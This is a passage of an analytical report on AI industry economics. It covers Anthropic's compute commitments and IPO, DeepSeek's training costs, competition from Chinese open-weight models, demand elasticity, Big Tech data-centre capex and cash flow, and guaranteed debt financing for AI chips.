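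Anthropic's obligations are much firmer than its customers'. At the end of September, customers had signed contracts for only $13.8 billion of future revenue, less than 2% of what Anthropic had promised to spend. Customers who prefer a rival's new model can often switch within weeks, but Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft "regardless of actual usage", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi. Some agreements are more flexible, and Inter Capital's *Meet the father of Claude* describes a contract with SpaceX for $1.25 billion of compute a month that either side can end with 90 days' notice. If how a model compares with its rivals determines where new spending goes, one poor generation of models could leave Anthropic paying for data centres it does not need.

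Some investors had already reacted to the slower growth. They cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in a week after the company disclosed financial details at an investor event, according to a Reuters report in the Arizona Daily Star, *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. Technology shares in general were falling at the time, so the slowdown may not have been the only cause.

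Anthropic nonetheless sold its shares easily. On 18 November it priced them at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 range it had set the week before, and increased the number on sale by about 19% to 980 million. The sale raised $81.3 billion, making it the largest stock market debut on record, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*. Existing shareholders sold about 24 million of the shares, so Anthropic received $79.4 billion before fees. It raised another $26 billion by selling shares privately to business partners, including some of its compute suppliers.

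The shares opened the next day at $111.50, 34% above the sale price (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). The banks that handled the sale also had an option to buy another $12.2 billion of shares. Even without that option, Anthropic raised about $105 billion in one week, more than three times its revenue for the first nine months of the year. That sum would pay for about 18 months of its compute commitments at the first year's rate, or less than 11 months at the average rate for the following years.

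## DeepSeek and the falling price of AI

A developer with the best model can charge more than the model costs to run, and it needs that margin to pay for training. How long the margin lasts depends on how soon someone else can sell a similar model. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a laboratory in Hangzhou, China, attached to the hedge fund High-Flyer, released R1, which *LLMs4All* (2025) describes as reasoning on a par with OpenAI's o1. R1 came only four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1, which suggested that the margin might last only months. DeepSeek also published R1's parameters under a licence that lets anyone run the model, change it or sell access to it.

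### What the $5.6 million covered

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the cost of training V3, the model DeepSeek released in December 2024 and then built R1 on, at $5.576 million. It multiplies 2.788 million hours of chip time, 96% of them for pretraining, by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The report says this total leaves out earlier research and trial runs. The total also leaves out salaries and the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1. Even so, many people concluded from it that DeepSeek had matched OpenAI for less than $6 million.

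DeepSeek's reported figure is believable for the final training run alone. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, which makes it much cheaper to train than its size suggests. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general scaling formulas to predict about 2.5 million chip hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million hours on better chips and performed no better than V3, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). DeepSeek had therefore made real algorithmic progress, even if some of the gap reflects Meta's choices.

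The omitted work can cost far more than the final run. If final runs took the same share of research compute spending at DeepSeek as at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, the research compute behind V3 would have cost between $25 million and $58 million. OpenAI spent far more on research and development in 2024, $7.8 billion, but that figure covers a whole company's research for a year, so the two are not directly comparable.

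Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, lost 17% of its market value, almost $600 billion, on 27 January. Investors had two reasons to sell. Developers might buy fewer chips if they could train and run good models with fewer. They also might never earn enough to keep buying chips if rivals could copy their models within months.

The large buyers did not cut their spending plans. Alphabet announced about $75 billion of capital expenditure for 2025 the following week, well above its 2024 spending, and Meta raised its forecast in April. A more efficient training method is also useful to a company that already has many chips, because it can apply the method to a bigger run. DeepSeek wanted more chips too. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had "never been the problem" and that American bans on shipments of advanced chips were. The buyers'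 decisions reflect what they expected to earn, but they could have been wrong about the danger from imitation.

### Training costs and a short lead

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a model that customers use for 100 million tasks a month. Running the model costs $0.50 a task. While nobody else has anything as good, the developer charges $2.50 a task and makes $200 million a month after running costs. Then a rival releases an equivalent model, and competition pushes the price down to $0.70. The developer keeps its customers but now makes only $20 million a month, and after a year the model is obsolete.

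| | Three-month lead | Six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Earned during the lead | $600 million | $1,200 million |
| Earned in the rest of the year | $180 million | $120 million |
| Training cost | $1,000 million | $1,000 million |
| Result | −$220 million | +$320 million |

The model is equally good in both columns. The developer breaks even with a lead of about 4.2 months. If the lead is shorter, investors have to cover part of the training cost. The developer could release a better model before the rival catches up and keep charging $2.50, but then it has to pay for training again. The rival may have spent much less, because it knew from the start that such a model could be built, and perhaps roughly how.

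Actual leads are hard to measure because they vary with the task. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The gap may be smaller on general benchmarks. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) recalls that in May Amodei put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese developer Moonshot released a model that rivalled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks. Benchmarks tend to make followers look closer than they are, because followers know which tests to prepare for. Still, a six-month lead would be long enough in the example, while a ten-week lead would not.

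### Cheap old models and expensive new ones

The price of any given level of AI capability has fallen steeply. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, tracked prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models, and found that the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell by a factor of 1,000 in two years. A company that had counted on several years of sales at GPT-4's original price to recover its training costs would have made a large loss.

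Falling prices do not always hurt the seller, because algorithmic progress and better chips have also cut running costs, which lets a developer charge less and keep the same margin. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) estimates that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, and argues that competition replaced technology as the main cause in May 2024. Its statistical test finds a break in the trend at that date. A break alone can't identify the cause, though the market did become much less concentrated over the period.

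Customers have mostly not kept the savings from falling prices. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price paid per token barely changed during 2025 because people moved to better models as they came out. Developers of closed models rarely change a model's price once it is on sale, but they keep releasing better models at similar prices. Anthropic, for example, launched Claude 4 Sonnet at nearly the same price as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The objection is therefore right about old models, but less clearly right about a company that keeps releasing new ones, as long as they arrive in time and customers care about the difference.

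Many customers don't care whether they use the best model. On Demirer and colleagues' index of benchmark results, the best model at the end of 2025 scored more than 0.7, but nine-tenths of the tokens people bought came from models scoring about 0.6 or less. The models used for programming averaged 0.51, and those used for translation averaged 0.32.

Price per task is a better guide to what a customer can save than price per token, because some models use many more tokens to do the same job. Chinese models cost between $0.04 and $0.50 a task, high-end GPT models $1 to $2 and Claude models $2 to $4, according to Artificial Analysis figures in Expansión's *Los modelos chinos de IA generan 10 veces menos ingresos* (2026). These are costs per attempt, and if the attempt fails, the customer may still have to pay a person to do the task. If a Chinese model costs $0.25, a Claude model costs $3 and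 a person would charge $40, Claude is worth the extra $2.75 as long as its success rate is at least seven percentage points higher. If the person would charge only $4, Claude's success rate would have to be at least 69 points higher, so the Chinese model is nearly always the better buy.

This helps to explain an odd pattern on OpenRouter. DonanımHaber's *Çinli yapay zekâlar kullanımda zirvedeler ama gelir üretmekte zorlanıyorlar* reports that open-weight models' share of tokens there rose from about 25% in December 2025 to more than 70% by September 2026. Yet Exame's *OpenAI e Anthropic faturam 10 vezes mais que todas as IAs chinesas* (2026) reports that Anthropic took more than half of all spending on the platform with 14.8% of the tokens. Its customers therefore paid at least 5.8 times as much per token as everyone else. OpenRouter makes switching easy and attracts many start-ups, so if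 imitation were going to destroy the leader's pricing power quickly, it should have happened there first.

### When lower prices raise total spending

During the DeepSeek sell-off, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded to pessimists by citing the Jevons paradox. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because people found so many new uses for cheaper steam power. If AI is like coal, total spending on it should rise as its price falls.

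Whether it does depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity sold rises when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity, ε, is the same at every price, total spending is proportional to

P^(1 − ε)

where P is the price. When ε is above 1, a lower price raises spending, and when ε is below 1, it reduces spending. The table applies this to the earlier example, in which imitation cuts the price from $2.50 to $0.70 while each task still costs $0.50 to run. The figures are monthly totals for all sellers.

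| | Tasks | Customers' spending | Running costs | Left for developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the price cut | 100 million | $250 million | $50 million | $200 million |
| After, ε = 0.5 | 189 million | $132 million | $94 million | $38 million |
| After, ε = 1 | 357 million | $250 million | $179 million | $71 million |
| After, ε = 1.5 | 675 million | $472 million | $337 million | $135 million |
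| After, ε = 2 | 1,276 million | $893 million | $638 million | $255 million |

At an elasticity of 1.5, customers spend 89% more, but developers have a third less to spend on training, and they must share it with the imitators. The elasticity would have to be about 1.8 for developers as a group to be no worse off. Nadella can therefore be right about total spending even if the developer that paid for the original model ends up worse off.

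Companies that sell computing power are in a better position, because running costs rise in every row as people use the models more. But if the price falls because each task needs less computing power, spending on computing power rises only if the elasticity is above 1, which is the case Jevons had in mind. DeepSeek had both copied a capability and made it more efficient. Chip investors therefore had some reason to worry about the elasticity, and developers had reason to worry even if it was high.

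Estimating how strongly buyers respond to price is difficult because good models are both expensive and popular, so high prices can seem to have little effect on demand. Demirer and colleagues avoided this problem by studying open-weight models that several companies host. The hosts charge different prices for the same model and change them often, so the researchers could compare hosts' sales of the same model on the same day. A host that charged 1% less sold about 1.11% more tokens. The standard error implies a 95% range of about 0.7% to 1.5%. Some of the response came from OpenRouter's software, which can automatically send requests to cheaper hosts.

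Even 1.11 is too high for the whole market. When one host cuts its price, it takes customers from other hosts of the same model, which adds nothing to the total. This switching would not happen if every host cut its price at once. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the elasticity for the whole market is well below their estimate and that lower prices do not increase total spending in the short run. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, also finds demand inelastic overall, although some very cheap models seem to have attracted so many new uses that total consumption rose sharply.

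Over several years the elasticity could be much higher. A company may redesign its customer service after token prices have fallen by 90%, but not because of a brief dip. Demirer and colleagues leave this possibility open. The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026), and the price of a given capability had been falling for years. This pattern is consistent with a high long-run elasticity, though better models and diffusion could also explain it.

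Two model releases hint at how better models and lower prices each affect usage. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its use on OpenRouter grew almost exactly as fast as use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was cheap and fast but not among the most capable models, appeared to bring in new usage. Demirer and colleagues followed each release for only about 20 days, too short a time for people to start using a better model for new kinds of work.

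### What Chinese developers earn

The companies closest behind OpenAI and Anthropic are mostly Chinese and earn far less. Epoch AI's October 2026 report on how Chinese AI companies make money put the AI revenue of the six leading firms at about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined. 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？* gives annual rates of about $4 billion for ByteDance, $2.4 billion for Alibaba, $1.8 billion for Z.ai, $1 billion each for Moonshot and DeepSeek, and $0.8 billion for MiniMax. The ByteDance and Alibaba figures mostly cover selling access to models and leave out other AI business. The research firm Rhodium Group reached a similar total but put DeepSeek at only $0.5 billion, so the figures for individual companies are rough.

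If these firms are about half a year behind and earn a tenth as much, a short lead would seem to be worth a lot of money. Gross margins suggest the same. The table combines the run rates in Epoch AI's report with Rhodium's margin estimates, as given in 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). The last column is calculated from the margin.

| | Run rate | Gross margin | Revenue per dollar of delivery cost |
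|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion | 65% | $2.86 |
| DeepSeek | $1 billion | 45% | $1.82 |
| Z.ai | $1.8 billion | 26% | $1.35 |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion | 18% | $1.22 |

The objection predicts prices close to the cost of running the model, with little left for training, and Z.ai and MiniMax are not far from that. But being ahead doesn't guarantee a wide margin, since OpenAI's gross margin in 2025 was 43%, no higher than DeepSeek's.

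Much of the revenue gap comes from giving the models away. On 26 August 2026, Z.ai put GLM-5.3 Flash on OpenRouter at half price and published its parameters the same day. Within a day 12 other companies were selling access to it, and by 15 September there were 26, eight of them charging less than Z.ai. Z.ai's share of the model's tokens fell from 88% to 22% in 20 days, and its daily volume fell by 70%, although total use of the model grew by 17%. 张 also reports an estimate that only about 8% of what customers spend on DeepSeek's models goes to DeepSeek. A closed developer equally far behind would probably have kept much more of its customers' spending, so the tenfold gap overstates what the lead itself is worth.

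Chinese companies also charge less at home. About 6% of the users of MiniMax's apps paid in the first nine months of 2025, about the same share as for ChatGPT. But a standard MiniMax video subscription costs as little as 55 yuan (about $8) a month, compared with $20 for ChatGPT Plus. Antena 3's *Nici măcar giganţii AI ai Chinei nu-şi dau seama*, relaying a New York Times report, says Chinese customers quickly switch to whichever service is cheapest. Chinese companies face tighter capital, limited access to advanced chips and a smaller pool of domestic profits too, according to Fortune (2026). Abroad, several American state governments have banned DeepSeek from their official networks, and some companies may avoid Chinese services regardless of quality.

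The gap may be narrowing for the most capable of them. Z.ai's run rate grew more than twentyfold between January and August 2026, from $74 million to $1.6 billion, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined run rate grew 3.5-fold. Growth is easier from a small base, but Z.ai's models also came much closer to the frontier in those months, and Fortune (2026) reports that large American companies were adopting Chinese models to control their AI budgets.

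Chinese developers are now trying to charge for models they used to give away. Moonshot published the parameters of its Kimi K3 in July 2026 under a licence that requires anyone who sells access to models and earns more than $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement. Moonshot has reportedly asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from K3. Amazon has agreed to share revenue with Z.ai. Such terms would limit how far the price of an imitation can fall, if courts enforce them. They might not, because American copyright law generally protects only human creations, and an automated process produces a model's parameters.

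Alibaba has less need to charge for its models because it also sells the computing power to run them. Its cloud revenue rose 45% in the second quarter of 2026, to $7.1 billion, and its chief executive credits open models with increasing demand for the cloud. Alibaba can therefore tolerate model prices close to running cost, and its presence in the market makes it harder for developers that sell only models to compete.

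Smaller Chinese developers depend on investors. Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised about 179 billion yuan ($27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026, almost six times their combined run rate and about 20 times what they raised from private investors in all of 2025. Rhodium calculates that investors valued Moonshot at 50 times its run rate and DeepSeek at 163 times, compared with 21 times for Anthropic. Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium report, told CNBC that these companies would rely heavily on a favourable stock market, which has historically been risky to count on in China. As long as investors keep funding them, they can keep undercutting the leaders without recovering their training costs.

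## The data-centre spending of the large technology companies

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the computing power they use. The biggest builders of data centres are Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Oracle, which plan more than $800 billion of capital expenditure in 2026. That is many times what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from their customers. Until recently, most of the money came from older businesses such as advertising, online shopping and office software, so growth in computing power for AI has depended on profits that had little to do with selling AI models.

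### Who builds the data centres, and why

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Oracle run clouds, which rent computing power to other organisations. Amazon (2026) reported that sales at its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), reached $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 39% more than a year earlier. Oracle's cloud is much smaller, but it delivered 850 megawatts of new AI capacity between June and August. In *甲骨文电话会*, 龙 reports that one of Oracle's chief executives told analysts that OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra at Oracle's Abilene site.

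The companies also use many of the chips themselves. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that about half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. The rest goes to DeepMind, its research laboratory, and to internal systems such as those that recommend content. Meta has no comparable cloud business. Outside estimates suggest that in mid-2025 it was using roughly half of its AI chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show people. That work earns money even if nobody pays for a chatbot.

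Some of the companies building data centres own shares in the AI developers they supply. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon recorded $53.4 billion of pre-tax income from outside its operations, mainly from its investments in Anthropic. That was nearly twice the $27.5 billion it made from its operations. Most such gains are increases in the estimated value of shares the owner still holds, so they provide no cash for chips. But owning the shares gives Amazon a second way to profit from Anthropic's growth, besides charging it for computing power.

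### Capex since 2023

The table gives capex in billions of dollars. The figures for 2023 to 2025 come from the companies' financial reports. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects the October plans for the first four companies, and Oracle's plan comes from CNA's *Oracle tops estimates as AI demand tempers cash-burn fears*.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 48 | 78 | 128 | about 220 |
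| Microsoft | 41 | 76 | 118 | 170 |
| Alphabet | 32 | 53 | 91 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135–145 |
| Oracle | 7 | 21 | about 50 (plan) | 90–95 |
| Total | 156 | 267 | about 460 | 810–835 |

The companies don't all count capex the same way. Microsoft includes equipment it leases, and Oracle's financial years begin in June. D'Innocenzio (2026) points out in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* that Amazon's total covers robots and satellites as well as data centres. Still, their combined capex has grown about fivefold in three years, or roughly 74% a year.

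Forecasters underestimated this growth. In December 2025, IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* (2025) forecast 2026 capex of just over $600 billion for the same five companies, about three-quarters of it for AI. Their plans now exceed that by more than a third. The Next Web (2026) reports that Wall Street's average estimate of 2026 AI capex rose from $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July.

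The companies have mostly hinted at their 2027 spending instead of giving figures. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", and Alphabet's finance chief said its capital spending would "increase significantly", according to TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter*. Bank of America estimates that capital spending by the large cloud companies could reach $1.163 trillion that year, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. SpaceX, which rents computing power to Anthropic, plans to raise its investment from $88.1 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a summary of Financial Times reporting.

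### How the companies pay

Operating cash flow is the cash a company's business brings in after running costs but before investment. Subtracting capex leaves free cash flow, which the company can save or pay to shareholders. According to the investment bank Jefferies, capex took 41% of the large American cloud companies' operating cash flow in 2023 and would take 92% in 2026 (New Kerala, *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power*, 2026).

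Profits have held up much better than free cash flow because of depreciation, which means that companies spread the cost of an asset over its useful life. Alphabet says this is generally six years for servers. If a company buys $60 billion of servers, its cash falls by $60 billion, but its profit falls by only about $10 billion a year for six years. Amazon therefore reported its highest operating margin ever in the third quarter of 2026, even though its free cash flow over the previous twelve months was minus $42.4 billion.

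A company that runs short of operating cash can borrow. In the first nine months of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider relatively safe. The companies owe interest on these bonds whether or not the new data centres earn anything. Oracle has the least room to borrow more. Asianet Newsable's *ORCL Stock Soars 7% After-Hours* puts Oracle's debt at $125 billion, well above the $90 billion of revenue the company expects this financial year, and S&P cut its credit rating in July.

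A company never has to repay money it raises by selling new shares, but its existing shareholders then own a smaller part of it. Oracle (2026) reported selling $20 billion of stock between June and August. Alphabet raised $12.4 billion from new shares in the third quarter and $28.7 billion from bonds, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss*.

Leasing data centres lets the companies postpone some of the expense. Meta owns only 20% of two data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, which should cost $41 billion in total. It will invest about $8 billion and start paying rent in 2028 and 2029, while other investors provide the remaining $33 billion. Capex therefore understates how much the companies have promised to spend. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and another $152 billion of obligations, including leases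 that had not yet begun. Together these are more than five times its 2026 capex, although some of the payments fall after 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*).

AI developers' long contracts help to raise all this money, because a lender can be more confident about a building if someone has already agreed to rent it. In September, Oracle had $664 billion of contracted revenue still to come and expected to receive about half of it within three years. Customers' advance payments for equipment also covered $11.36 billion of Oracle's $28.5 billion capex between June and August. These contracts still depend on the customers paying, and OpenAI accounts for so much of Oracle's contracted revenue that one analyst told Reuters that Oracle had to show its growth "isn't just an OpenAI story anymore".

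### Spending overtakes cash flow

In June 2026, Epoch AI extrapolated the five companies' cash flows from their filings since the release of GPT-4. Operating cash flow was growing by about 23% a year and cash capex by about 70%. If both trends continued, capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI did not model how much the new data centres might add to the companies' income.

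The table compares each company's third-quarter results with the date when Epoch AI's trends crossed for that company. Oracle's quarter ended in August. Microsoft's figure comes from Ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה* and Meta's from Meta (2026).

| | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 | When capex would overtake cash flow on trend |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −$33.5 billion | around June 2026 |
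| Alphabet | −$9.1 billion | early 2027 |
| Oracle | −$5.4 billion | before June 2026 |
| Meta | −$2.1 billion | third quarter of 2027 |
| Microsoft | +$18.6 billion | third quarter of 2028 |
| Total | −$31.5 billion | third quarter of 2026 |

Capex overtook operating cash flow in the quarter Epoch AI had projected, exceeding it by about $31 billion. Alphabet's result includes a one-off payment of $5.2 billion for a European fine, but total free cash flow would still be well below zero without it. Meta counts some lease payments that Epoch AI leaves out, which could matter for Meta's small deficit but not for the total. Alphabet and Meta ran out of free cash flow earlier than their trends implied.

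One quarter could still mislead, since Amazon collects much of its cash in the last three months of the year. Over the twelve months to September, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together had $62 billion of free cash flow, 70% less than a year earlier. Strong Christmas sales might make the quarterly total positive again, though the four companies planned another $232 billion of capital spending before the end of the year.

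These companies are not about to run out of money. Alphabet alone had $265.1 billion in cash and marketable securities. But most of the five are losing the ability to pay for data centres out of their own earnings, so they are becoming more dependent on bond investors' willingness to lend.

### How Anthropic obtained a gigawatt of chips

Anthropic announced $50 billion of American data centres in November 2025, when its run rate was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the project. Other companies borrowed this money on the strength of Anthropic's promise to pay rent.

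Most of the money is for TPUs, AI chips that Google designs. AI XPV Platform, a company created for the purpose, arranged to borrow $34.5 billion from investors led by funds run by the asset manager Apollo. It uses the money to buy more than a gigawatt of TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and repays the debt. The investors provide the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, so they always have chips to seize if Anthropic stops paying.

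Broadcom, which profits from sales of TPU systems, has guaranteed most of the debt. Epoch AI gives the terms.

| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest rate | Guaranteed by Broadcom |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury bonds | yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | no |

Suppose Anthropic stopped paying rent with $20 billion of guaranteed debt and $3 billion of B debt still outstanding, and the chips then sold for $12 billion. The guaranteed lenders would receive the $12 billion, and Broadcom would pay them the remaining $8 billion. The B lenders would get nothing, and they charge a higher rate because of that risk. If the A2 lenders had charged the B rate, the interest on their $24 billion would be $660 million a year higher. Broadcom's guarantee is worth less than that, because the A2 lenders' first claim on the chips also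 lowers their rate.

The buildings have similar financing. Developers at five sites borrowed $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of capacity, which they will lease to the cloud company Fluidstack. Anthropic rents from Fluidstack, and Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Even with Google's promise, lenders charge 7.75% interest at the Lake Mariner site. Google received rights to buy shares in that site's developer, TeraWulf, in return for its support.

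Epoch AI concludes that a shortage of finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Investors arranged much of the money before Anthropic's revenue surged, which supports this conclusion. But only $4.5 billion of the debt for the chips came without a guarantee, so the financing is at least as much evidence of lenders' faith in Broadcom and Google as of their faith in Anthropic. Anthropic would be most likely to default if demand for AI collapsed, so the guarantees might be needed when the chips would fetch little and Broadcom and Google were losing business of their own.

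Broadcom, Apollo and the investment firm Blackstone hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts this way through 2028. At a similar cost per gigawatt, the chips alone would require nearly $700 billion. Broadcom probably could not guarantee most of that.

### Circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier invests in, lends to or guarantees a customer that buys from it. Broadcom and Google are both doing this. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI and rents computing power to it, and Amazon and Google have the same relationship with Anthropic. Meta also plans to raise $95 billion with support from the chip suppliers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, according to Finance.ua.

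Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends all of it on the chipmaker's chips. Those chips cost $4 billion to make. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales and $6 billion of gross profit, but it has $4 billion less cash. In effect, it has paid $4 billion in manufacturing costs for shares in the developer.

Whether this was a good exchange depends on how well the developer sells the services it runs on the chips, and the first year's accounts look the same either way. If banks and hospitals pay $15 billion for those services, outside money has covered the price of the chips and the shares are probably worth something. If nobody buys the services, the chipmaker has given away its products and must eventually write off the $10 billion investment.

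A better test is whether the developer's revenue from outside customers covers its compute bill. Anthropic failed this test in 2025, when investors, including two of its suppliers, had to pay for more than a third of its compute. Amazon and Google still own part of Anthropic, but its customers now pay it more than its compute costs. OpenAI also failed the test in 2025, when Microsoft charged it more than its revenue.

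Passing the test doesn't settle the matter completely, because some of Anthropic's customers are start-ups that pay for Claude with money from their own investors and might stop if that funding ended. Shareholdings can also spread losses through the industry. Alphabet's third-quarter profit fell partly because it lost $8.7 billion on investments, including its stake in SpaceX.

### Is it a bubble?

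David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, made the best-known calculation of how much AI needs to earn. In September 2023 he took Nvidia's annual sales of AI chips, about $50 billion, and doubled them to include the other costs of a data centre. He doubled that again because companies that use the chips need to make a profit too. AI would therefore have to earn $200 billion to pay for a year's chips. By June 2024 Nvidia's expected sales had tripled, and Cahn raised his answer to $600 billion. Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* compares this with actual AI revenue of roughly $50 billion to $100 billion.

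The calculation gives a much larger answer for 2026. If three-quarters of the five companies' capex is for AI, they are spending about $615 billion on it this year. Applying Cahn's second doubling gives $1.2 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined run rate of about $130 billion this autumn.

But the companies don't need to recover a year's spending in a year. Suppose that 65% of the $615 billion buys servers that last six years, the share and lifetime Alphabet gives, and the rest buys buildings that last twenty. Depreciation then comes to about $77 billion a year. At Cahn's 50% margin, $155 billion of annual revenue would cover this, before interest and electricity. If the companies keep spending at this rate, the required revenue rises to about $930 billion a year after six years. Cahn's figure is therefore better understood as a level revenue has to approach over time.

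Revenue from renting out computing power has so far grown quickly enough. The table gives the latest quarter in billions of dollars.

| | Revenue | Growth in a year | Increase on the same quarter a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 46.0 | 39% | 13.0 |
| Microsoft Azure | 33.2 | 48% | 10.8 |
| Google Cloud | 30.7 | 103% | 15.6 |
| Oracle cloud infrastructure | 7.4 | 121% | 4.1 |

Together these clouds take in about $174 billion a year more than they did a year ago. By the same method, the AI part of the five companies' 2025 capex requires only about $87 billion a year. The comparison favours the companies, since not all cloud growth comes from AI and Google Cloud's revenue includes sales of TPUs. The clouds' growth also includes payments from the developers. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, and Anthropic was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year by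 the third quarter. Together that is about $65 billion more than in 2025. This increase could account for more than a third of the clouds' growth, and investors are still paying part of OpenAI's bills.

Dubach also objects that chips may become obsolete sooner than the accounts assume. If servers lasted three years instead of six, their annual depreciation would double. Oracle's recent experience suggests the opposite. 龙 reports that every contract for AI chips that came up for renewal between June and August was renewed or resold at a 20% higher price, although most of the chips were at least four years old. Oracle has an obvious interest in publicising this, and the whole industry was short of chips at the time, which makes these prices a much weaker test of old chips' value than prices during a surplus would be.

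Many investors were not reassured. The combined market value of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft fell by almost $900 billion after they reported their third-quarter results in October. Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion of that in a day, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth*. Investors were now worried about the cost of buying so many chips, whereas in January 2025 they had feared that efficient models would reduce the need for them.

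They were also worried about the businesses that pay for the chips. Alphabet's search advertising grew at its slowest pace in five quarters, and Amazon's online stores grew by only 2%. Alphabet's managers acknowledged that AI answers and the Gemini chatbot do not yet bring in as much advertising revenue as ordinary search links. If people switch from those links to AI, Alphabet could have less income to spend on building data centres.

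Cloud sales were growing rapidly at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, so the sell-off was not a sign of weak demand for computing power. Microsoft was the only one of the four companies with positive free cash flow in the quarter, and its shares barely fell. Investors seem to have objected mainly to how much cash the other three were using. None of the four responded by reducing its planned spending to save money, but they will find it harder to sell new shares if their share prices keep falling.

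### Chips, memory and power

Leading developers have been able to expand faster than the chip industry because most of the world's AI chips were used for other work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier laboratories at Google and Meta together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15% to 20%. OpenAI's computing power was growing about fourfold a year, while the world's total was tripling.

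This can't go on for long. If OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the total and both growth rates continue, their share after t years is:

20% × (4/3)^t

Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% in five. If all five leading developers grew this fast from a combined 40%, they would reach 80% in about two and a half years. After that, they could grow only slightly faster than the world's supply of chips.

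If chip performance per dollar keeps improving by 1.5 times a year, capital spending would have to grow about 2.7-fold a year to increase the supply of computing power fourfold. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $7 trillion in 2029, around 7% of the world's current annual output. Epoch AI believes such growth would be feasible only if AI had started to accelerate the economy dramatically. Even without that acceleration, it does not expect progress to stop, because constant spending would still add chips for years and the chips would keep improving.

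Each dollar of spending also buys less computing power if suppliers can't keep up with demand and raise their prices. Epoch AI finds that high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI chip, made up 63% of the cost of AI chip components by May 2026, up from 52% in early 2024. Three companies dominate the supply of memory, and Jefferies says the shortage has given them unprecedented power over prices. Some of the growth in capex is therefore going to memory makers' profits instead of more computing power.

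A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build but only $0.9 billion a year to operate, so companies can easily afford to pay more for electricity. The difficulty is getting enough of it where and when they need it. At $38 billion per gigawatt, the $615 billion of AI spending in 2026 would build about 16 gigawatts of data centres, more than eight times OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025. Each site needs land, permits and a large power supply before its chips can run.

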